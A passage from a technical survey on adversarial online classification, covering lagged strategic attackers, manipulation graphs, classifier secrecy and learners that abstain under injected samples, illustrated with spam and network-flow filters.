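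Li and colleagues don't report the step size used in their experiments, so the 1% figure applies to the step size in their theorem. Ten rounds is also a very short lag. On a link that carries a thousand new flows per second, it lasts a hundredth of a second, while an attacker who builds a copy of the model from observed decisions would need far longer. The bound is 10% of $Z$ at a lag of 100 rounds and reaches $Z$ at about 1,000 rounds. But a longer lag would protect the learner only while its model was still changing. The cost in the experiments levelled off after 15,000 to 30,000 rounds, and if the matrix had also settled by then, even a very old copy would have been accurate.

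### From drift to policy regret

The same reasoning gives a bound on policy regret against attackers with an outdated view. Let $f_t(A', A)$ be the learner's cost in round $t$ if it uses $A$ and the generator has responded to $A'$. The response-aware cost is then $F_t(A) = f_t(A, A)$. Adding and subtracting $F_t(A_t)$ splits policy regret into two parts:

$$\sum_t \big[f_t(A_{t-\xi}, A_t) - F_t(A_t)\big] \;+\; \Big[\sum_t F_t(A_t) - \min_A \sum_t F_t(A)\Big].$$

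The first sum is the effect of the lag, and the second is the Stackelberg regret that the same sequence of models would have had against clairvoyant generators. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) uses this split for physical systems whose behaviour depends on earlier control decisions, and calls the first part the "stationarization cost".

If $f_t$ changes by at most $G$ per unit change in the old model, the first sum is at most $G$ times the largest drift in each round, or

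$$\frac{G\,\xi Z}{\sqrt{1/4+\tau}}\,\sqrt T$$

in total. For a fixed lag this is sub-linear, so the learner's policy regret against lagged attackers is sub-linear exactly when its Stackelberg regret against clairvoyant ones would be.

*Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage* (Anava, Hazan and Mannor, 2013) turned this idea into an algorithm. It takes small steps based on the costs $F_t$ and has policy regret of order $\sqrt T$, whereas the best earlier bound for convex costs was of order $T^{2/3}$. A learner that moves slowly enough doesn't need the batches of Arora, Dekel and Tewari, because the model the adversary remembers is always close to the current one.

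So a short lag doesn't remove ROLC-NC's Stackelberg regret against clairvoyant attackers. In the one-weight example, ROLC-NC settles at the same weight, with a Stackelberg regret of 0.45 per round, whether attackers see the current model or an old one, because the two weights are equal once learning has stopped.

ROLC-C can benefit more from the argument if it is given the lag, because it can then undo the manipulation using the matrix the generator saw and compute the gradient of $F_t$ for its own matrix. Its policy regret is then at most its Stackelberg regret bound plus the drift term. In the example with 100 features, ten-round delays and half the flows malicious, the drift term adds at most 0.2 per round to a bound of 3.0 over 100,000 rounds. Over ten million rounds, it adds at most 0.02 to a bound of 0.3.

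This requires everything that ROLC-C's own bound requires, including the convexity that fails at Li and colleagues' default settings. It also rests on two further assumptions:

- The generator's response and the learner's cost must both change gradually with the model.
- The true flows must not depend on the learner's earlier models. Anava and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and they also assume that the learner can work out what any other recent sequence of choices would have cost.

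The learner also needs to take small steps. In the one-weight example with a label delay and an observation lag of ten rounds each, the learner reacts to features that attackers chose in response to its weight from 20 rounds earlier. If its steps are larger than about 0.06, it overshoots and the weight keeps swinging instead of settling. The theorem's step size is about 0.001, far below this limit.

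### Manipulation graphs

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that hiding a classifier that changes abruptly can make the learner's worst case many times worse.

Every sender wants the classifier to accept it, and a manipulation graph describes how senders can change their features. Each node is one possible version of the features, and an arrow from $x$ to $x'$ means that a sender whose true features are $x$ can change them to $x'$. A sender can follow one arrow or keep its true features. Let $k_{\text{out}}$ be the largest number of versions any sender can choose from, and $k_{\text{in}}$ the largest number of starting points from which senders can reach the same version.

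The learner sees only the final version and the true label. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule in a known class would make no mistakes if every sender responded to it. The best fixed rule then has zero loss, and the learner's policy regret equals its number of mistakes. They compare three models of what senders know and do. In the table, $d$ is the Littlestone dimension of the class, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

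| What senders see | What a sender does if no version looks acceptable | Mistakes of the best deterministic learner |
|---|---|---|
| The current classifier | Stays where it is | $k_{\text{out}}\,d$ |
| The current classifier | May move to another version anyway | at most $k_{\text{in}}k_{\text{out}}\,d$ |
| Earlier classifiers only | May move to another version anyway | at most $k_{\text{in}}k_{\text{out}}\,d/(1-\gamma)$ |

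In the last row, senders respond to a weighted average of the earlier classifiers. The latest one has weight 1, the one before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, senders respond to the previous round's classifier, which corresponds to an observation lag of one. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the ten latest classifiers have about two thirds of the total weight. Students who judge a university's admission rule by the cutoff scores of past years behave roughly this way.

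### How old rules cause new mistakes

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from senders who keep following a rule the learner has abandoned. Shao and colleagues show this with a graph made of many small stars. Each star can represent a newsletter, with a draft $B$ in the middle and two finished formats, $L$ and $R$. In one step, a sender can turn the draft into either format or a finished version back into the draft, but can't go from $L$ to $R$. The correct filter accepts only $R$ for one newsletter and only $L$ for all the others, and the learner doesn't know which newsletter is the exception.

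If senders see the current filter, the learner needs only one mistake. It starts by accepting $L$ for every newsletter. The first mistake must involve the special newsletter, so the learner switches to accepting $R$ for that newsletter. From then on, a sender with the special draft sees the change, chooses $R$ and gets through.

Senders who rely on past filters respond late when the learner switches. Suppose the filter has accepted $L$ for a long time and $\gamma = 0.9$. After the learner switches to $R$, a sender with the special draft still chooses $L$, because $L$ has more weight in the average. The filter rejects it, which is a mistake because the correct filter would have accepted the draft in format $R$. After $n$ rounds of the new rule, $L$ still has weight $0.9^n$, which first falls below one half at $n = 7$, so an adversary that keeps sending the special draft can force seven more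 mistakes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it can force 69.

The learner can't get around this by accepting both formats for a while, because the adversary would then send someone whose true version is $L$, whom the correct rule rejects. Shao and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner can face at least on the order of $\min\{d/(1-\gamma),\, N\}$ mistakes, where $N$ is the number of rules in the class. The limit of $N$ applies because a very lenient learner makes at most $2N$ mistakes whatever $\gamma$ is, even if senders have long memories. It accepts every version that any remaining rule accepts, and drops a rule only when that rule has wrongly accepted someone. The versions that the correct rule accepts therefore always stay accepted, so senders can rely on the past.

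### What rejected senders reveal

The factor $k_{\text{in}}$ has a different cause. Suppose three starting versions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ all have an arrow to $x_0$, and the correct rule accepts exactly one of the three. The learner rejects everything, and the adversary sends the version that rule accepts. If the sender stays where it is when no move would get it accepted, the learner sees its true version and knows the correct rule after one mistake. If the sender moves to $x_0$ instead, the learner sees only $x_0$, which could have come from any of the three.

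In a larger example, whether hopeless senders move changes the number of mistakes about tenfold. One node at the top connects to ten nodes in a middle layer, and each of these connects to 20 nodes of its own in the bottom layer. Each rule accepts a single bottom node, so there are 200 rules. If hopeless senders stay put, a deterministic learner can find the correct rule with about 20 mistakes. It first rejects everything, which reveals the correct middle node, and then tries the 20 nodes below it. If hopeless senders may move anyway, the adversary can hide the middle node and make the learner try the rules one by one, which takes about 200 mistakes.

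Hiding the classifier can produce such moves because a sender with a slightly wrong idea of it may think that one version has a small chance and switch to it, even though the current classifier rejects every version within reach. Publishing the classifier prevents these moves only if senders with no chance of acceptance then leave their features alone. If they alter their features anyway, the factor $k_{\text{in}}$ applies with or without secrecy, and hiding the classifier adds at most the factor for memory. Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some settings, but not that both can be unavoidable at once.

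The upper bound on mistakes comes from a learner that changes slowly. It keeps the same classifier until it has made a fixed number of mistakes with it, about $\ln 3/\ln(1/\gamma)$, then updates on only the last mistake. This number is 12 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 111 for $\gamma = 0.99$. By that last mistake, the older classifiers have at most a third of the weight, so a sender who can reach an acceptable version chooses one. The idea is the same as in Arora, Dekel and Tewari's batches, except that mistakes rather than rounds determine the length of a batch.

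Shao and colleagues also consider senders who learn by trial and error. These senders usually choose the version with the best record, but experiment with a probability of about $1/\sqrt T$. Even with only two possible rules, the number of mistakes can then grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, because some senders keep trying versions that the correct rule rejects. Regret can still be sub-linear, but the number of mistakes no longer has a fixed limit.

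### Hiding the classifier from whom

Shao and colleagues' bounds are for deterministic learners. An adversary can predict such a learner's next classifier and choose a sender accordingly, even if the sender knows only the earlier classifiers. Hiding the current classifier therefore confuses the senders without confusing the adversary that chooses among them.

Hiding the current model can hurt a learner that draws its classifier at random. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) let the adversary see the probabilities and choose a sender before the draw. The learner can achieve sub-linear Stackelberg regret if senders see the drawn classifier, but an adversary can force linear regret if they see only the probabilities.

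A sender who sees the drawn classifier responds to that classifier alone. The learner's expected loss is then the average of the individual classifiers' losses, each measured against the sender's response to that classifier, as in the analysis of the exponentially weighted forecaster. If the sender sees only the probabilities, it sends the version most likely to be accepted. That choice depends on all the classifiers at once, so the learner's expected loss no longer equals that average.

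*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) improved the regret for the open version to order $\sqrt{T \log N}$ for $N$ rules, the same order as without manipulation. For the case where one rule is perfect, the paper gives a simple method that shows how openness helps. The learner usually picks a random rule from those still consistent with its data, but occasionally it accepts everyone. When it accepts everyone, senders have no reason to change their features, so the learner sees the true ones and can work out from the graph which rules would have made a mistake. With 1,024 rules and 10,000 rounds, this happens in about 2.6% of rounds. The method works only if senders know when this is happening, because a sender who expects an earlier filter would still alter its features, and the learner would misread them.

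Randomness doesn't always reduce the number of mistakes. Hutton and colleagues prove that when the class contains a perfect rule and each node in the graph has at most $\Delta$ neighbours, any learner can be forced to make on the order of $\min\{\sqrt{Td},\, d\Delta\}$ mistakes. In long runs, this lower bound is of order $d\Delta$, the same as for deterministic learners. Shao and colleagues leave open what a randomised learner can achieve when senders respond to old classifiers.

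### Gradual and abrupt changes

By the drift argument, hiding the model should hardly matter, but Shao and colleagues find that it can multiply the number of mistakes. Both results follow from the fact that an outdated view of the model matters only if the model has since changed. The distance between the current model and the one $\xi$ rounds earlier, summed over all rounds, is at most $\xi$ times the total distance the model travels.

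With the theorem's step size, gradient descent moves the classifier a total distance of at most order $\sqrt T$, in many tiny steps. A learner in a manipulation graph may change its classifier only a few times, but each change can turn acceptance into rejection for a whole group of senders. If the learner makes $n$ changes and senders are $\xi$ rounds behind, the lag affects up to $n\xi$ rounds. That is a large increase if the learner would otherwise have made only $n$ mistakes, but it doesn't grow with $T$. In both settings, the average harm per round from a fixed lag tends to zero as $T$ grows. Shao and colleagues' result matters most for systems that make few decisions between major changes, such as university admissions, and least for an email filter that processes millions of messages under nearly the same rule.

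Small steps aren't enough if senders respond abruptly. Suppose a filter accepts emails whose feature is at least 0.600, and senders can raise theirs by up to 0.1 but never go further than necessary. If features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tenth of the senders move to exactly 0.600. If the threshold then rises to 0.601 without their knowledge, they all fail, although nearly all could have met it. Li and colleagues' generators can't fail this way because their features change smoothly with the model and they benefit from any improvement in the scores.

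Spammers can easily protect themselves against a small change of threshold, so this is a weaker argument for secrecy than it looks. A spammer who aims for 0.610 instead of 0.600 is safe from a threshold increase of up to 0.01, and only those who started between 0.500 and 0.510 have to give up. If the senders are legitimate, the same change hurts the provider until the senders learn to leave a margin.

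How fast each side adapts relative to the other also affects where they end up. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies senders who adapt gradually instead of at once. If they adapt much faster than the learner updates, the two sides settle at the Stackelberg outcome in which the learner leads. If the learner updates much faster, the senders become the leaders, and the learner always plays its best response to their current behaviour. In one setting with logistic regression, both sides prefer the outcome in which the senders lead. So although a learner that updates slowly makes an attacker's lag harmless, updating slowly isn't necessarily its best strategy.

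### How long a secret lasts

Everyone who receives a decision learns something about the classifier. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) measures how quickly this knowledge accumulates when people share the outcomes they observe. The experiments use three data sets, including one on credit card fraud, and classifiers that are never retrained. Within 100 shared outcomes, the accuracy of a secret deterministic classifier fell to what it would have been if everyone had known it exactly. A randomised classifier remained more accurate even under full disclosure, because people still couldn't tell which of its components would judge them. Ahmadi and colleagues' result on unseen random draws supports the opposite conclusion, but it describes the worst sequence of senders an adversary could choose, not typical data.

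A provider can also partly disclose its classifier. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a provider that publishes a set of possible classifiers and uses one without saying which. It assumes cautious senders, who change their features only if the change guarantees acceptance under every classifier in the set. Suppose the classifier tests only one of two features, which must be at least 0.6, and senders don't know which feature it tests. They can move by a distance of at most 0.1. A sender at (0.55, 0.3) can't be sure of acceptance and does nothing, while one at (0.55, 0.7) raises its first feature and is accepted in either case. If the classifier actually tests the first feature, full disclosure would have let both senders in.

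Ambiguity about which classifier is in use can raise accuracy above what the best linear classifier could achieve without manipulation, because a nonlinear boundary ends up separating the senders who give up from those who adapt. A provider could stop all manipulation by announcing a classifier together with its exact opposite, but qualified senders would then stop adapting too. Hikri and Rosenfeld find that partial disclosure usually works best. They study an offline setting with a single classifier and simulated senders.

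In the newsletter example, hiding the filter wouldn't help even if senders were cautious. A cautious sender with the special draft, told only that the filter accepts either $L$ or $R$, has no version that is certain to get through. The sender therefore leaves the draft unchanged, and the filter rejects a sender who deserved acceptance.

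## Injected samples and the option to abstain

A spam filter that can't classify a message could hold it for a person to read instead of accepting or rejecting it. Goel and colleagues let their learner abstain in this way when they introduced the model of injected samples. If the learner can't abstain, an adversary can play the halving game with injected samples and make it misclassify every one.

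Before play begins, the adversary picks a distribution for the clean samples and a true classifier from a class the learner knows. Each round then has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject a sample.
2. If it does, it chooses the sample. If not, nature draws one from the clean distribution.
3. The learner sees the sample and either predicts its label or abstains.
4. The learner receives the correct label.

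The adversary may inject as many samples as it likes, but every label agrees with the true classifier. The learner never finds out which samples were injected. It is evaluated on its mistakes, which are wrong predictions on any sample, and its clean abstentions, which are abstentions on samples the adversary did not inject. Abstaining on an injected sample is not penalized.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where these penalties are realistic. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or it can wait. A wrong guess wastes work whichever program is running. Waiting only loses a speed-up, which matters for ordinary programs but not for ones an attacker wrote to slow the machine down.

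### Why one regret isn't enough

The true classifier makes no mistakes on any sequence, so a learner that always predicts has regret equal to its number of mistakes. External regret and policy regret are equal here, because the true classifier would also have made no mistakes if the adversary had reacted to it.

When the learner can abstain, its error should count both mistakes and abstentions on clean samples. Mistakes alone are not a sufficient measure, since a learner that always abstains makes none. Abstentions on injected samples are left out because the learner can't avoid a penalty on those samples otherwise. If half the samples were midpoints from the halving game, it would be penalized on about half of all rounds, whether it predicted or abstained.

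The two counts can be added, but a provider may not want to weigh them equally, since losing an email can do much more harm than taking a minute of a reviewer's time. The provider also can't tune the balance by watching the results. Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that the learner can't compute its own abstention error because it doesn't know which samples were clean.

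### Abstaining whenever in doubt

The most cautious learner predicts only when all classifiers that fit the labels so far agree, so it never makes a mistake. For thresholds, these classifiers disagree only in the gap between the highest sample labeled "pass" and the lowest labeled "flag". Every midpoint in the halving game falls in this gap, so the learner abstains, which incurs no penalty.

Clean samples rarely fall in the gap. Among any $n$ clean samples, only the two nearest the threshold, one on each side, could be in doubt if they arrived last. The latest clean sample is equally likely to be any of the $n$, so the learner abstains on it with probability at most $2/n$. Injected samples can only narrow the gap, so the bound still holds when they are present. Over a million rounds, the learner therefore abstains on at most about 29 clean samples on average.

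The same caution fails for intervals. Suppose a rule flags flows whose mean packet length lies in some interval, and no flow so far has been inside it. A tiny interval around any new flow would fit all the data, so the cautious learner keeps abstaining. It would do better to guess "pass", because a wrong guess would reveal where the interval is. For rules with up to $k$ intervals, Goel and colleagues describe a learner that predicts only when the nearest samples on both sides have the same label. It makes at most $k$ mistakes and abstains on the order of $k \log T$ times on clean samples.

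### A known clean distribution

For other classes, the learner needs a general way to tell which mistakes are worth risking. Suppose first that it knows the clean distribution. It still can't replace the class with a finite list of classifiers, even if every classifier in the class agrees with one on the list for nearly all clean samples. An adversary can inject samples from the small region where the two disagree, and then perhaps no classifier on the list fits all the labels.

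Goel and colleagues instead use the distribution to measure the remaining uncertainty. Let $V$ be the set of classifiers not yet ruled out, and let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that $V$ shatters $k$ fresh clean draws. For example, $\rho_1(V)$ is the probability that the classifiers in $V$ disagree about the label of a fresh clean draw. If the class has VC dimension $d$, then $\rho_k(V) = 0$ for every $k$ above $d$.

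The learner starts with $k = d$. When a sample arrives, it computes what $\rho_k$ would be after each of the two possible labels. If both values are at least 60% of the current $\rho_k$, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake leaves it with the smaller value and reduces $\rho_k$ by at least 40%. Once $\rho_k$ falls to $T^{-k}$, the learner moves on to $k - 1$.

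The learner rarely abstains on clean samples. If $V$ could still shatter the same $k$ draws whichever label the new sample got, then $V$ shatters those draws and the new sample together. For a clean sample, this has probability $\rho_{k+1}(V)$, which is already tiny when the learner works with $\rho_k$. This gives a bound of about $d^2 \ln T$ mistakes and $6d$ clean abstentions. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,400 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions.

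Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow with $d$ and not $d^2$. The square arises because the learner starts a new budget of mistakes, proportional to $k \log T$, for each value of $k$. Blanchard and colleagues later proved the conjecture by combining all the values into one weighted potential:

$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V), \qquad \rho_0(V) = 1 \text{ if } V \text{ is not empty.}$$

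For a new sample, let $V_0$ and $V_1$ be the sets of classifiers in $V$ that label it "pass" and "flag", respectively. The learner abstains if $\Theta(V_0)$ and $\Theta(V_1)$ both exceed $\frac34\Theta(V)$. Otherwise it predicts the label whose set has the larger potential. It changes $V$ only after a mistake, when it discards the classifiers that made the same wrong prediction.

Each mistake multiplies the potential by at most $3/4$. The potential starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, because the true classifier always stays in $V$. After $M$ mistakes, therefore, $1 \le (3/4)^M (1+\beta)^d$, which gives

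$$M \le \frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

The bound on abstentions uses the earlier observation about shattering. Summed over all $k$ with the weights $\beta^k$, it becomes

$$\Theta(V_0) + \Theta(V_1) \le \Theta(V) + E,$$

where $E$ is the weighted probability that $V$ shatters the new sample together with $k$ fresh draws. If the learner abstains, the left side exceeds $\frac32\Theta(V)$, so $E$ must exceed $\frac12\Theta(V)$. But for a clean sample, the average of $E$ is

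$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \beta^k \rho_{k+1}(V) = \frac1\beta \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta^j \rho_j(V) \le \frac{\Theta(V)}{\beta}.$$

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this average exceeds $\frac12\Theta(V)$ with probability at most $2/\beta$, so the expected number of abstentions on clean samples is at most $2T/\beta$.

With $d = 10$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\beta = T$, the learner makes at most about 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean samples in expectation. Reducing $\beta$ to 10,000 lowers the mistake bound to 320 but raises the abstention bound to 200.

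The halving game shows how the learner uses up its potential. Suppose clean samples are uniform between 0 and 1, and the threshold could still lie anywhere in an interval of length $\ell$. Then $\Theta = 1 + \beta\ell$, and the learner abstains only if $\ell$ is below $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1{,}000{,}000$, an adversary that sends midpoints can force 20 mistakes, each halving the interval. The learner then abstains on all further midpoints without penalty, and clean samples land in the remaining interval about once in a million rounds.

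The adversary's knowledge makes little difference here. The mistake bound holds for every sequence of samples whose labels fit some classifier in the class, so it doesn't matter whether the adversary sees the current model or chooses the true classifier only at the end. The abstention bound requires only that each clean draw be independent of the past. It would hold even if the adversary saw each clean draw before deciding whether to replace it, because a clean draw makes the learner abstain with probability at most $2/\beta$ regardless.

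The method of Goel and colleagues requires knowing the clean distribution accurately, which is difficult. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the method relies on probabilities so small that estimating them naively would take $T^{O(d)}$ clean samples. Even when the distribution is known, computing the weighted potential typically takes time exponential in $d$.

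### The cost of not knowing the distribution

A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution has to learn from a stream that mixes clean and injected samples. Goel and colleagues solved this problem for classes of VC dimension 1 and for classes of rules that flag everything inside a box. Such a rule might flag every network flow whose packet lengths and packet gaps each fall within a given range.

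For boxes, the learner keeps the smallest box around all samples labeled "flag". When a new sample falls outside this box, the learner counts the earlier samples that lie outside the box in some feature, on the same side as the new sample and no further out. If there are at least $\alpha$ of them, it predicts "pass". If that prediction is wrong, the box grows to cover those feature values. With $p$ features, each earlier sample can contribute to at most $p$ such mistakes, so the learner makes at most $pT/\alpha$ of them in total. If the count is below $\alpha$, the learner abstains. Among any $n$ clean samples, at most $2(\alpha + p)$ are close enough to the true box that some set of injected samples could make the learner abstain on them. With the best $\alpha$, both error counts are of order $\sqrt{pT\log T}$.

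For classes of VC dimension 1, a similar method makes at most $2\sqrt{T\ln T}$ mistakes and abstains on at most $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ clean samples. Over a million rounds, these bounds are about 7,400 and 3,700, compared with 48 and 2 for a learner that knows the distribution.

Edelman and Goel proved that much of this gap is unavoidable. Their proof uses rules like those in Blanchard and Kpotufe's example, where each rule has its own string of tokens and flags exactly the prefixes of that string. This class has VC dimension 1. With a million rounds, the proof uses 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds each. In the first block, each sample is a single token drawn at random from 1,000 possibilities, one of which begins the true string. In the second block, each sample is that correct token followed by one of 1,000 possible second tokens, and each later block extends the correct prefix in the same way. The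 adversary picks one block at random for nature to draw and prepares the other 999 in advance.

The blocks all look alike, so an abstention in any round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being clean. Predicting is no safer when the learner sees a new token before the correct one has appeared, because the new token is correct with probability at least 1 in 1,000. This happens for about 430 samples in each block, so every learner's expected number of errors, counting both mistakes and clean abstentions, is at least about 430. A learner that knew the clean distribution could abstain in the other 999 blocks. In general, the expected total is at least of order $\sqrt T$, even though this adversary is oblivious.

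### Oblivious injections

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary is oblivious. Their method runs a huge number of learners, each based on its own guess about which rounds are clean. Each learner estimates shattering probabilities from the samples in the rounds it treats as clean. At least one guess is correct, and the learner using it makes few mistakes and abstains on few clean rounds.

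The combined learner must do nearly as well as this candidate without knowing which one it is. It discards candidates that have made too many mistakes and ignores the first predictions of each of the others. A candidate that has predicted often with few mistakes has been right most of the time, so a majority vote among such candidates is reliable. For any $\alpha$ up to $1/3$, the learner makes on the order of $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes and has about $d^2T^{1-\alpha}$ clean abstentions, ignoring logarithms. At $\alpha = 1/4$, both grow like $T^{3/4}$. With logarithms included, the bound on abstentions is then more than a million for a run of a million rounds, even with $d = 1$ and constants left out.

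A provider with an archive of trustworthy clean mail can skip the search for clean rounds. Yu and Blanchard's bound for the candidate with the correct guess also covers this case, but its constants are large. For $d = 1$ and a million rounds, about 30 million clean samples would guarantee fewer than 23 mistakes, with clean abstentions in at most 18% of rounds.

Blanchard and colleagues found a method that needs neither an archive nor candidates. It replaces the shattering probabilities with a count over the learner's own history. A set $U$ of past samples is unresolved if every labelling of $U$, combined with the known labels of the other past samples, fits some classifier in the class. The new potential sums $\beta^{|U|}$ over all unresolved sets, including the empty one, where $|U|$ is the number of samples in $U$ and $\beta$ is now small.

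A count is harder to manipulate than a fraction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 past samples are unresolved on their own, and the adversary injects 99,000 copies of a sample whose label is already certain. These copies teach the learner nothing about clean data and leave the count at 100, but they lower the fraction of unresolved samples from 10% to 0.1%.

The rule for abstaining is the same as before. Each new sample multiplies the potential by at most $1+\beta$, and each mistake multiplies it by at most $3/4$. The potential never falls below 1, so after $M$ mistakes

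$$1 \le \left(\tfrac34\right)^M (1+\beta)^{T-M},$$

which limits $M$ to about $3.5\,\beta T$.

To bound the number of abstentions on clean samples, call a past sample bad if the learner would have abstained on it had it arrived last. A bad sample must belong to unresolved sets that make up a fixed share of the potential. Each unresolved set has at most $d$ members, so any history contains at most about $2d/\beta$ bad samples. If the adversary is oblivious, the clean samples could have arrived in any order with the same injected samples around them, so the $n$th clean sample is bad with probability at most about $2d/(\beta n)$. Summing over all rounds gives a bound of order $(d/\beta)\log T$. Blanchard and colleagues remove the logarithm by giving older samples more weight in the potential.

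The argument does not use the clean distribution itself, so it would still hold if the adversary also chose the clean samples, as long as they arrived in random order.

For any $\alpha \in [0,1)$, with a suitable $\beta$, the learner makes on the order of $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ clean abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues prove a matching lower bound by running several copies of Edelman and Goel's construction side by side. The lowest achievable total of mistakes and clean abstentions is therefore of order $\sqrt{dT}$.

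For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 3,200. At $\beta = \sqrt{d/T}$, the explicit bounds for the potential without age weights are about 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 clean abstentions, or 1.1% and 3.9% of all rounds. A provider with human reviewers may find this acceptable, but these bounds are far above those for a known distribution, which are 480 and 2. The lower bound has a constant of $1/1024$, so in this example it rules out only totals below about 3.

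### Adaptive injections

An adaptive adversary can't force more mistakes from this learner, because the mistake bound holds for every sequence of samples with consistent labels. But it may cause more abstentions on clean samples. If the injected samples depend on earlier clean ones, reordering the clean samples would change the injections. The latest clean sample is then no longer interchangeable with the earlier ones, so the argument about bad samples fails.

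A sender can be adaptive in this sense without seeing other people's mail. If it changes its next message because the filter stopped the last one, its messages depend on the clean mail that trained the filter. This dependence on clean samples causes the difficulty, and hiding the model doesn't necessarily prevent it.

The earlier methods for boxes and for VC dimension 1 avoid the problem by counting the clean samples on which some set of injections could make the learner abstain. Edelman and Goel extended this approach by looking for small sets of labelled samples that determine the label of another sample, whatever else the adversary adds to the history. For linear classifiers with two features, it is useful to know which of two samples the true classifier scores higher. The total error is then of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. Their method doesn't extend to three or more features.

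Yu and Blanchard covered linear classifiers with any number of features. In their method, an adaptive adversary can try to inject samples that make the candidates' estimates wrong. Suppose the samples are mailing lists and addresses, and each rule flags one list and one address on it. No rule flags more than two samples, so the VC dimension is at most 2. Once the learner has identified the flagged list, only the addresses on that list are still in doubt. If lists can contain any set of addresses, the flagged list might include most clean addresses but none of those the learner stored for its estimates. The learner would then wrongly estimate that clean samples are almost never in doubt.

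The reduction dimension measures how vulnerable a class is to such errors. Given any $n$ test samples, consider the sets of classifiers that could remain after the learner has seen at most $l$ labelled samples, and count two sets as one if they produce the same labellings of the test samples. The class has $l$-reduction dimension $D$ if this count is at most $n^D$ for every $n \ge D$. For thresholds, the remaining classifiers always form an interval, so the count is about $n^2$. For the mailing lists it is at least $2^n$, so no finite $D$ is large enough.

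If $D$ is finite, a moderate number of clean samples gives accurate estimates for all the possible sets at once, whatever the adversary injects. The learner must also limit $l$, so it updates its set of classifiers only after mistakes. For linear classifiers with $p$ features, $D$ is at most of order $p^2 l$.

Blanchard and colleagues improved this method by giving each candidate the weighted potential, a shorter list of stored samples and a weight. When the combined learner makes a mistake, the candidates that made the same mistake lose half their weight. When it abstains, the candidates that would have predicted gain weight. For linear classifiers, the combined learner makes on the order of $T^\alpha + p^5\log^5 T$ mistakes and $p^5T^{1-\alpha}\log^5 T$ clean abstentions. In terms of $T$, these rates match those for an oblivious adversary up to logarithms. But with ten features ($p=10$),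 $p^5\ln^5 T$ alone is greater than $T$ until nearly two trillion rounds.

The table shows the best known orders for the total of both counts in long runs, leaving out logarithms in the last two columns.

| Class | Known distribution, any adversary | Unknown distribution, oblivious adversary | Unknown distribution, adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | $\log T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
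| Linear classifiers, $p$ features | $p\log T$ | $\sqrt{pT}$ | $p^{5/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Any class of VC dimension $d$ | $d\log T$ | $\sqrt{dT}$ | no sub-linear bound known |

The missing entry is an open problem. Nobody has shown that an adaptive adversary can force linear error on a class of finite VC dimension, and Yu and Blanchard expect that it can't.

All these results assume that the labels are correct and that some classifier in the class fits them. Heinzler took a first step beyond this assumption with a learner for thresholds that tolerates random label errors.

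### When abstaining hides the label

If abstaining means that a person reads the message, the learner receives the label afterwards, as the model assumes. But a network might apply a default treatment to a doubtful flow and never inspect it. The learner then receives a label only when it predicts, a setting known as censored feedback.

This makes no difference when the clean distribution is known, because the weighted-potential learner changes its set of classifiers only after mistakes, and it always receives the label after a mistake.

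When the distribution is unknown, computing the history potential requires labels for all past samples. Using only the samples whose labels arrive would invalidate the argument about bad samples, because the learner's decisions would determine which samples enter the history. Blanchard and colleagues instead keep every sample without its label and use labels only to narrow the set of classifiers after mistakes.

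The set of remaining classifiers now depends on the order of the clean samples, because that order affects which mistakes the learner makes. The proof accounts for this by covering every set of classifiers that could remain. To limit the number of these sets, the learner returns to the full class at regular intervals, about every 44,000 rounds for $d = 10$, $T = 10^6$ and $\beta = \sqrt{d/T}$. Against an oblivious adversary, both counts keep the same asymptotic order, apart from an extra $d\log^3 T$ clean abstentions. The explicit mistake bound is about four times the bound for the simpler potential with all labels.

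For adaptive adversaries, the number of candidates grows instead, because each one also includes a guess about the rounds in which it will make mistakes and the correct labels in those rounds. A candidate can therefore run without receiving any labels. The guess is correct for one candidate, and the error bounds increase only by a constant factor.

Under censored feedback, the learner still sees the label after every prediction, whether it predicted "flag" or "pass". These guarantees therefore don't cover Cesa-Bianchi's spam filter, which never gets labels for the mail it blocks.

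## Low regret and accuracy on clean data

An attacker may send samples only to spoil the training, as in the 2008 attack on spam filters. The provider then cares about accuracy on the rest of the stream, but a regret bound covers the attacker's samples too. In this section, a round is clean if the attacker neither altered nor inserted its sample.

### From the whole stream to the clean part

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $T$ rounds is malicious, and the learner's external regret is at most $R$. For any fixed model $u$,

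$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \big[\ell_t(w_t) - \ell_t(u)\big] + \sum_{\text{malicious}} \big[\ell_t(w_t) - \ell_t(u)\big] \le R.$$

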